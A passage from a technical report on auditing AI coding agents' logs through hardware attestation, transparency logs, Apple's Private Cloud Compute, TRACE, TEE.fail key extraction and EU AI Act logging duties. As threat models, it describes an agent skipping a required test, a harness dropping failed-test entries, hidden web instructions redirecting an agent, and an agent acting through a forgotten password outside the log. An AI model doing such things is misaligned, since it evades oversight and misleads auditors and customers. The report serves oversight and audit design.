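3. The company enters the provenance in a public transparency log before it uses the image.
4. The processor signs m together with the recorder's new public key.
5. The verifier confirms that m is in the log and that the provenance meets its policy.
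6. A key service outside the company's control encrypts a log-signing key to that public key, so that only the measured recorder can use it.

Birkholz and colleagues describe the last step for a different secret, the key that decrypts a machine-learning model. A manufacturer sells devices that contain the encrypted model, and its server releases the key only to a device that passes hardware attestation.

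| Link | Attack it stops | What breaks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed source | Somebody adds a line that drops failed tests | The other links correctly identify a dishonest recorder |
| SLSA provenance | Somebody builds the recorder from different code | The auditor can't connect m to the source she trusts |
| Public log | The company uses a special build for one customer | The company can approve an altered recorder without anyone else learning of it |
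| Hardware attestation | The company runs one program and reports the hash of another | The approved hash is only a label |
| Key release | An altered program signs the log | Any program with the key can sign, whatever the measured server is running |

A recorder could instead sign with the key pair it created in step 4, and the auditor would accept only entries signed with that key. But the auditor might not discover a mismatch until weeks later, whereas a key service refuses an altered recorder before it writes anything.

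A key service can also help an auditor detect withheld logs by counting sessions. Suppose the company runs the agent twice on the same task, each time with a recorder that works correctly, and shows the auditor only the run in which no test failed. Both logs would pass every check. If the service issues a new key for each session and publishes a record of every key it releases, the auditor can see that there were two sessions and ask for the missing log.

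### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already combines hardware attestation with a transparency log, though for privacy rather than audit. Its *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that process AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple records the measurements of all the code on these servers in an append-only transparency log. Before sending a request, the user's device checks the servers' measurements and encrypts the request's key only to servers that match a release in the log. If Apple started a server with unlisted software, users' devices wouldn't send it anything it could decrypt.

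In the terms of RFC 9334, the user's device is both verifier and relying party, so it runs the check itself on every request and no one has to hire an auditor. A customer's software could likewise refuse any of the coding agent's commits whose log came from an unlisted recorder.

Apple also publishes the software images for outside inspection within 90 days of logging a release. An image could therefore be in use for weeks before researchers can examine it, but Apple can't quietly remove the log entry in the meantime. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can check the log's consistency, download the programs for each release and boot a release on a Mac. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports that Apple has released source code for some components, including the one that builds and validates the servers'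 evidence. For the rest, researchers have to study compiled programs, which is slower and makes a hidden fault easier to miss.

The servers have no remote shell and no general-purpose logging, because Apple wants to keep no trace of a user's request. A recorder for agents is meant to keep records, but it could also deny administrators access, since an administrator who can open a shell on a running recorder can change what it writes without changing the launch measurement.

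Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an assessment by a security company, objects that these guarantees to users are limited because Apple effectively owns the keys behind them. Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys, writes the software and publishes the log. If it certified a key held outside a genuine server, it could sign any measurement it liked. Apple's manufacturing process addresses part of this concern. Staff photograph each server's components at high resolution before sealing it, and several teams check it again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. These checks would make it hard for a few employees to slip in a false server, but they protect less well against a decision by Apple itself. The coding company can more easily convince its customer because it doesn't make its own processors.

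### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a specification that applies hardware attestation to agents' records. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that OPAQUE, which sells confidential-computing products, developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August 2026 that it would provide neutral governance for the specification. Several of the backers sell the hardware or services that TRACE requires, so they benefit if customers come to expect attested records.

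*TRACE v0.1* (2026), the project's own description, includes a sample record. The signature covers all its fields, but the evidence behind them varies:

| Field | What it contains | What a reader has to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| `runtime` | The type of processor and the measurement | The processor and its maker |
| `build_provenance` | The builder, a hash and a SLSA level | The builder, and whoever assigned the level |
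| `model` | The model's name, version and a hash of its weights | Whoever supplied the hash |
| `policy` | A hash of the rules and whether the runtime enforced them | The measured runtime |
| `tool_transcript` | A hash of the tool calls and their number | The measured runtime |
| `data_class` | A label, such as "confidential" | Whoever classified the data |
| `appraisal` | The verifier's verdict | The verifier |
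| `transparency` | The address of a log entry | The log and its witnesses, if it has any |

The project overstates its case when it says a reader can verify each field independently. The sample gives a weights hash for one of Anthropic's Claude models, but a company that calls Claude over the internet could only copy that hash from someone else. The sample's issue time is also in June 2025, a year before the date in its log address. This mismatch is harmless in an illustration, but a verifier that checked only the signature would accept it in a real record.

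For the failed test, the main problem is that TRACE's reference software enforces rules only on tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol. Like the proxy described earlier, it would miss a test run on the local machine, so a record with no false entries could contain only steps 0 and 7 and omit step 3. The company could avoid this by making the test program available only through the protocol.

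OPAQUE (2026) makes broader claims in its press release, quoting its chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, as saying that the industry can control what agents are allowed to do and "prove what they actually did". Mboizi (2026) is more careful in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, noting that the evidence doesn't show that a model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful. The project's documents also exclude side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a processor's physical or timing behaviour.

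Infosecurity Magazine's coverage describes no independent testing, which would be more informative than either account. The Linux Foundation cites nearly 135,000 downloads from PyPI in ten weeks, but automated builds often download the same package repeatedly, so that figure doesn't show how many organisations use the package. Version 0.1 is a developer preview whose format may still change. Its governance arrangements have also changed. The foundation's announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the coalition.

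Sokolov (2026) proposes a similar combination with a narrower claim in an individual IETF draft, *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*. The draft ties a signed record of one action to hardware evidence about the machine that produced the record. Sokolov says this "does not turn a self-reported action or outcome into an independently observed fact".

Sokolov tested hardware attestation with an emulated TPM and Veraison, an open-source verifier. The verifier rejected evidence with an unexpected measurement and evidence with one altered byte. Sokolov didn't test replayed evidence, and the verifier's unmodified TPM scheme did not compare nonces. A company that deployed the scheme without adding that comparison could accept month-old evidence as proof of a server's current state.

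### What a measured recorder can miss

Hardware attestation identifies the program that is running but doesn't show whether it works correctly. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the unmodified SWE-agent dropped tool calls from its records. A processor would still have reported the expected measurement, because the code was unchanged. A reviewer might have found the fault beforehand by testing how the harness handles parallel calls.

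The recorder also depends on what other programs send it. If the company puts only the recorder in a protected virtual machine and leaves the harness on an ordinary server, an altered harness can run all eight steps but send the recorder only seven events, which the recorder will sign. To prevent this, the measured code has to include the harness and the program that runs the tests.

If everything runs in one virtual machine, the agent's shell commands run beside the recorder, and a command that gains full privileges could change the recorder's memory after the processor has measured it. A safer design puts the agent's workspace in a second protected virtual machine, and the measured harness starts every command from outside that machine.

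Even then, the agent may have another route to the outside world, such as a forgotten password for a different server, and its actions there wouldn't appear in the log. Sokolov wants the recorder to capture each action at the point where it can take effect. The key service can help enforce this by giving the repository password only to the measured harness, so the agent can't push a commit without an entry. It can't do the same for a local test, which needs no password.

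The measurement also doesn't indicate whether the model behaved acceptably. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) says that a related kind of credential for running software "authenticates the container and not the content". The same model can give different outputs for the same input, and instructions hidden in a web page can redirect an agent without changing its model or its harness. If the agent skips the difficult test at step 5, m is the same as if the agent had fixed the bug properly, so the auditor has to find the skipped test in the recorded command.

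*VET Your Agent* (2025) criticises designs that rely entirely on one mechanism, such as trusted hardware. It treats an agent as a set of components, each with its own method of proof. For the coding agent, hardware attestation could cover the harness, the model provider's copies could cover the model calls, and a receipt from the code host could cover the push. A flaw in the processor would then leave the other two proofs intact.

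### Trust in the chip maker

Whoever controls the processor's signing keys can produce evidence for code that isn't running. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers could forge evidence if they compromised the factory process that installs the keys. The auditor can't detect such a forgery from the evidence, so she has to trust the processor maker's staff, factories and design.

The designs have had serious flaws. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first software-only attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against memory changes. In February 2025, Google disclosed that a weakness in how AMD processors checked signatures on microcode, the processor's low-level instructions, let an attacker load a malicious version. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update, and a verifier can then reject machines that haven't installed it.

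Physical attacks have been harder to defend against. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*. They placed a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory to observe the encrypted traffic. According to SC Media, they recovered cryptographic keys from machines using Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including keys for signing hardware evidence. SecurityWeek reports that the device costs less than $1,000 to build from ordinary parts, and that two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on the older DDR4 memory. The researchers also broke hardware attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which relies on the same protected virtual machines. Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Nvidia's H100 are the three chip platforms that TRACE v0.1 lists.

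In its reply, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP isn't meant to resist physical attacks. SC Media reports that Intel doesn't plan one either. That position is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears a remote intruder, since the attack requires physical access to the machine. It is little help when the suspect owns the server, because the company in the example could open its own machine, extract the key, and sign false evidence that an honest recorder was running.

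Apple does plan for physical attackers. To limit what they can gain, it hides users' identities from the systems that route requests, so an attacker who has broken into one server can't steer a chosen person's data to it. This defence wouldn't work for the coding agent, because the company decides where its own agent runs.

The company could instead run the recorder in an independent provider's data centre, where it would need the provider's help to reach the hardware. The verifier would then accept evidence only from particular machines there, an option that Birkholz and colleagues describe for cases where physical possession matters. The company should also register the evidence and the log's head in a witnessed log on the day of the run, so that a key extracted weeks later can't be used to replace them.

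## Auditing a record and judging a claim

An auditor who investigates the coding agent six weeks after the run should begin with what the company said about the run. She may receive a log, a signed statement, several proofs, build provenance and hardware evidence. If she checks these before deciding what they need to show, she can end up with many valid signatures and no answer for the customer.

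### From a statement to an auditable claim

Suppose the company told its customer, "The agent tested the fix without any problems." Nobody can check this as it stands, because it doesn't specify what counts as a problem, which test runs it covers or which records would settle it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* calls a claim auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The company's statement could become:

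| Element | In the example |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Testing rules, version 3: a run is clean if it includes every test in `test_parser.py` and ends with exit code 0 |
| Scope | Every test run in session 0117, on 1 October 2026 |
| Records and writers | The harness's log (the company); process records (an independent hosting provider); copies of the model traffic (the model provider) |
| Decision rule | One run that wasn't clean contradicts the claim; support requires evidence that the records cover every run |

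The company and the auditor should agree on these terms before either looks at the log again. Otherwise the company could choose whichever definition of "problem" fits the entries that survive. Similarly, before financial auditors accept an assignment, they ask whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained.

The audit ends in one of three verdicts. The claim is "contradicted" if the records establish that an action in scope broke the policy. It is "supported" if every action in scope complied and there is evidence that the records captured all of them. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

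An authentic record of one failed test is enough to contradict a claim that no test failed, however much of the log is missing. Supporting the claim is much harder because it requires a record, other than the test harness's own log, that would have shown any failure.

Some violations are omissions. Suppose the rules required a manager to approve each push, and the record shows no approval for one of them. This contradicts the claim that the rules were followed only if the record of approvals is complete for the period when the manager could have approved that push.

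Unlike financial auditing, the method makes no allowance for sampling or minor errors. One trivial exception among ten thousand actions would contradict a claim about all of them, so a company that can't rule out exceptions should make a weaker claim.

### Working through the records

With the claim fixed, the auditor continues in this order:

1. She gets the keys, the policy and an early checkpoint from people other than the company. The customer's contract names the identity that signs for the harness, the five witnesses and the approved build platform. The customer also has a copy of the testing rules, and a witness gives her the checkpoint it cosigned on the day of the run.
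2. She verifies the signature on the statement's DSSE envelope, along with its type and trusted time. She then recomputes the hash chain and compares the number of entries and the head with those in the statement.
3. She verifies that the statement is in the transparency log, that the log extends the witness's checkpoint, and that at least four of the five witnesses cosigned.
4. She looks for gaps in the entry and session numbers and for times that don't make sense. Every entry in the log should be earlier than the first cosignature that covers it.
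5. She compares the harness's provenance with the repository, workflow, builder and options in the contract. If there is hardware evidence, she also compares the measurement.
6. She compares the log with the independent records in both directions, looking for actions without entries and entries without actions.
7. She applies the decision rule.

An audit starts with the keys because every later check depends on them. If the company supplies its own key and checkpoint along with the log, all the cryptographic checks could pass even on a log the company wrote last week.

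### When a check fails

A failed check is usually a reason to ask for another record rather than proof of fraud:

| Check | What failure looks like | Innocent explanation | Guilty explanation | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The company can't produce the testing rules it cited | Nobody kept the old version | It wants rules that fit the log | The customer's dated copy |
| Keys | The statement carries a key that isn't in the contract | The company replaced its key | It signed a new log with a new key | A notice of the change from before the dispute |
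| Envelope and chain | The signature fails, or a hash doesn't match | A database reformatted the entries | Somebody edited an entry | The original bytes from a backup |
| Inclusion | There is no proof for the statement | The log was down during the run | The company never submitted it | The log operator's outage records |
| Consistency | No proof can connect two signed checkpoints | The operator restored its server from an old backup | The operator kept two trees | Checkpoints stored by witnesses |
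| Witnesses | Only two of the five cosigned | Three were offline | Three had already cosigned a different tree | The witnesses' own records |
| Times and numbers | Session 0116 is missing, or 0117 entered the log nine days late | A session crashed, or a queue got stuck | The company discarded one session or rewrote the other | A key service's count of sessions |
| Provenance | No provenance exists for the harness's hash | An engineer built an urgent fix by hand | An engineer built a harness that drops failures | A rebuild from the reviewed source |
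| Independent record | The hosting provider recorded two test processes, but the log lists one run | A developer ran a test by hand | The harness dropped an entry | A record of which program started each process |

If a log's operator restores an old backup and then signs a tree that conflicts with an earlier checkpoint, it has broken the log's rules, even if it meant no harm. The auditor can no longer rely on that log to establish a single history.

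*Auditable Claims* advises auditors to report a lost log separately from the verdict on the claim. The same approach makes sense for other failed checks. A broken signature may show that the company keeps poor records, while an independent record still shows that every test passed.

### What the checks decide about the failed test

How far the procedure gets depends on what the company did:

| What happened | First check to fail | Verdict on the claim that every run was clean |
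|---|---|---|
| The company kept the honest log | None | Contradicted by entry 3 |
| The company deleted entry 3 weeks later and signed a new statement | Inclusion or consistency | Contradicted, if the original log or an independent record survives; otherwise undecidable |
| An altered harness dropped the failure, and the hosting provider kept process records | Provenance or the independent record | Contradicted by the second test process |
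| An altered harness dropped the failure, and no other record exists | Provenance, if the contract requires it | Undecidable |
| Every test passed the first time, and the independent records cover the whole session | None | Supported |

In the first case, every check succeeds but the claim is still false. The checks establish that the log is the one the company wrote that day. The auditor must then read both the log and the commands. If the command at step 5 skipped the empty-input test, that run wasn't clean either, because the rules require every test.

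### Five states of evidence about the same emails

*Auditable Claims* illustrates the three verdicts with an invented case. A firm's agent emails documents, and the firm says that a person approves every external email. The auditable version of this claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. For each one, a person must have approved the recipient and the attachment through the firm's authorisation server before the agent sent it. The agent writes its own log, the server records approvals, and the mail gateway records deliveries.

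| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | The claim is undecidable, since a configuration doesn't show what the agent sent |
| All three records agree about one email | That email complied, but the others still need checking |
| The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no approval | That email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
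| The agent's entry names no approval, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for that email |
| The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

The fourth email does not prove that the agent hid something, because the agent's log may have dropped an entry by accident, or a person may have used the same account. The firm could settle such cases in future by having the gateway record which program sent each email.

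The "contradicted" verdict also depends on when the lost hour occurred. If it had come before that email, the missing approval could have been in it, and this verdict would be "undecidable" too.

Nobody has yet tested the method on real audits. *Auditable Claims* proposes a test in which researchers would plant violations in complete records, delete some of the evidence, sign the shortened log again, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict.

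### Rewriting "our logs are complete and tamper-proof"

The company could never support this claim, since no log is tamper-proof and no record can show that every event of every kind left a trace. The checkable parts of the claim are about integrity and completeness, which need different evidence and should get separate verdicts:

> For every coding session in October 2026, the log in our archive matches the head that four of our five named witnesses cosigned within ten minutes of the session's end.

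> For the same sessions, under version 2 of our logging policy, every command the hosting provider recorded our harness starting has a log entry with the same arguments and exit code, and every logged command has a matching process.

The second statement is limited to "our harness" so that a test run by hand doesn't count as an omission. One mismatch would contradict either statement. If the hosting provider had lost its records for 12 October, the auditor could still support the integrity statement but couldn't decide the completeness statement unless another day's records contradicted it.

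These statements are narrower than the original slogan. They leave out anything the hosting provider can't observe, such as whether the agent used a forgotten password to reach another server. They also don't cover the first ten minutes after a session, when the company could still change the log. Customers can decide whether those gaps matter.

### Committing to a set of runs in advance

A company can also mislead people by showing them only a selection of accurate records. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) describes a system for checking results from experiments with AI agents. The paper distinguishes sufficiency, whether someone can recompute a result from the retained evidence, from coverage, whether that evidence includes every run the experimenter committed to.

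Evidence is sufficient to judge a claim if, whenever two possible runs leave the same evidence, the claim is true of both or false of both. The evidence in the example of the two harnesses did not meet this condition.

Zhu and Chang tested their verifier on 1,392 historical records from simulated hotel sales between buying and selling agents. It matched all five verdicts from their earlier manual audits. In one experiment, it rejected a comparison between agents with and without a safeguard because the two groups had used different formats for their offers. A hash chain would have verified those records without revealing the flaw. The verifier also detected all 11 planted faults and flagged none of the eight harmless changes.

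Five verdicts are too few to show that the verifier is accurate, and Zhu and Chang designed the faults themselves. They treat the agreement only as evidence that the verifier faithfully automates their manual audit. Their comparison with other kinds of record is more useful. Neither transcripts with outcomes nor ordinary signed receipts could settle any of twelve kinds of claim, because they left out information such as the buyer's private preferences or the rules of the experiment.

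Zhu and Chang tested coverage by signing a list of 30 planned transactions before running the agents, then withholding the last receipt. The other 29 receipts still formed a valid chain, like any truncated log, but the verifier returned "inconclusive" because the list had 30 items. When they withheld the private data instead, the verifier could confirm that all 30 receipts were present but couldn't check the economic results. The method added about 0.4 milliseconds and 9.9 kilobytes per transaction.

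One operator held all the keys in this test, and the system can't detect a transaction that the operator kept off the list. The written rules may also be unclear to outsiders. When Zhu and Chang asked a language model to predict the verifier's answers from the specification, it got only 3 of 11 right. This evidence is weak because it comes from one model in an unplanned second attempt, after the planned test produced no usable answer. But it suggests that two auditors should try a decision rule on sample records before anyone relies on the rule.

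A coding agent chooses its steps as it works, so the company can't list the agent's test runs in advance. The company can instead commit to a list of sessions, which would expose a withheld session much as a key service's count does.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs from high-risk AI systems. According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, an agent's risk category depends on what it does, and high-risk uses include scoring credit applications and filtering job applicants' CVs. An agent that fixes a parser would probably not be high-risk, but the logging duties would probably apply if the company used the same harness for an agent that filters CVs.

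AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, reproduces the relevant provisions in a guide that isn't legally binding:

| Provision | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The system's provider, when designing it | Automatic logging over the system's lifetime, covering events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring after sale and monitoring during use |
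| Article 19 | The provider | Keeping the logs under its control for an appropriate period, at least six months unless other law provides otherwise |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | The same for logs under the deployer's control |

None of these provisions mentions tamper evidence. On their wording, a text file that an administrator can edit would qualify as an automatic log. They set minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result.

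A log that somebody could have altered silently can still be useful evidence, since Hugging Face's investigators learned a great deal from logs by comparing several sources. A Help Net Security piece, written by someone building a tool that signs agents' logs, goes too far in arguing that such a log has no value as evidence. But a company with only an editable log has no good way to show a regulator that nobody edited it. The piece also argues that signing each action with a key the agent doesn't hold, and chaining the signatures, would satisfy the purpose of Article 12. If the company held the key itself, though, a regulator would still have to trust the company.

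AESIA's guide recommends protecting logs against unauthorised access and unwanted changes, but it doesn't mention hash chains or signatures. In one of its examples, the organisation has an independent professional, who neither develops nor administers the system, capture the records. This would separate the log's writer from the people most likely to want entry 3 removed, although the organisation would still choose the professional.

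Articles 19 and 26 oblige a company to preserve only the logs under its control. The most useful evidence against the company is often a record that somebody else controls, such as a code host's receipts or a model provider's copies of the traffic, so a contract has to require the preservation of those records.

The logging duties don't apply yet. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk as part of regulated products, such as medical devices. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). High-risk systems already on the market before the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended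 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Standards for logging

The Act leaves technical detail to standards, most of which are unfinished:

| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft; in the formal approval stage since 28 August 2026 | Requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems |
| prEN 18229-1 | European draft; under approval in late September 2026 | Logging for the purposes of the AI Act |
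| AI Identity Management System (AIMS) | IETF working-group draft, version 00, September 2026 | Agents' identities, permissions and audit records |

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) plans to publish *AI trustworthiness framework*, now the draft prEN 18229-1, on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties begin. If the EU then cites the standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that products made to it meet the corresponding legal requirements. The draft builds on ISO/IEC 24970, whose European edition had been scheduled for June 2027, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, so a delay to one could delay both.

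The CEN draft, which has a clause on log protection, defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness". This is much broader than the sense used for hash chains. A company might write that its logs "have integrity" because the chain verifies, and a regulator might read this as a claim that nothing is missing or false.

Under the draft's definition of traceability, an authority must be able to use the logs to verify that the system operated as the version placed on the market. An auditor therefore needs reliable information about which software ran, as well as what it did. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires the company to keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which could take much longer than six months.

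The AIMS draft addresses tampering more directly. *Auditable Claims* quotes its requirement that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident", which applies only to software that claims to follow the draft. Three of the draft's six authors, Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, had earlier proposed a framework for agents' permissions that relied on existing standards instead of new protocols (*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, 2026).

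The minimum audit fields in AIMS include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient or the option that skipped a test. AIMS also leaves policy and compliance criteria to each deployment. A tamper-evident log that follows AIMS may still be of little use to an auditor unless the company adds the arguments and a policy she can check.

### Choosing the least that is enough

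Many situations don't need every mechanism. Developers debugging their own agent want detailed entries and have no reason to falsify them. A hash chain has low overhead and reveals accidental damage. Signatures and witnesses would add little unless the developers suspected a colleague of editing the log.

A customer has more reason to be suspicious, but it can protect itself with little effort by collecting a signed statement of the log's entry count and head after each run. This doesn't require a transparency log, although a trusted timestamp would help the company if the customer later claimed the statement had arrived late. The customer also needs an independent record to expose omissions.

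A regulator usually has no earlier copy of the record and may hear different accounts from several parties. According to an individual IETF draft on evidence of agents' actions, such evidence must be complete enough to reveal omissions, captured at the time of the action, tamper-evident and verifiable without the operator's cooperation. A regulator that suspected the company would need evidence of this kind, although Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require far less. Hardware attestation is worth adding when no outside party can observe the important actions, such as a test run on a machine the company controls.

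| Situation | Least set of mechanisms | Why this is enough, and why less isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Internal debugging | Detailed entries with commands and results; a hash chain | The readers trust the recorder. Without arguments and results, they couldn't find the fault, and without the chain they might miss damaged or missing entries in the middle of the log. |
| Customer dispute | The same log, with a right to read it; a signed entry count and head that the customer receives after each run; one independent record of the disputed kind of action | The customer's copy prevents later rewriting, and the independent record can expose omissions. Without either, the customer has to take the company's word. |
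| Regulator's inquiry | Numbered sessions in a witnessed transparency log; provenance for the harness; an independent record; logs and payloads kept for the legal period or longer | Witnesses give a latecomer one history, session numbers reveal missing runs, and provenance identifies the approved software. Without the independent record, the regulator could contradict the company's claims but rarely support them. |
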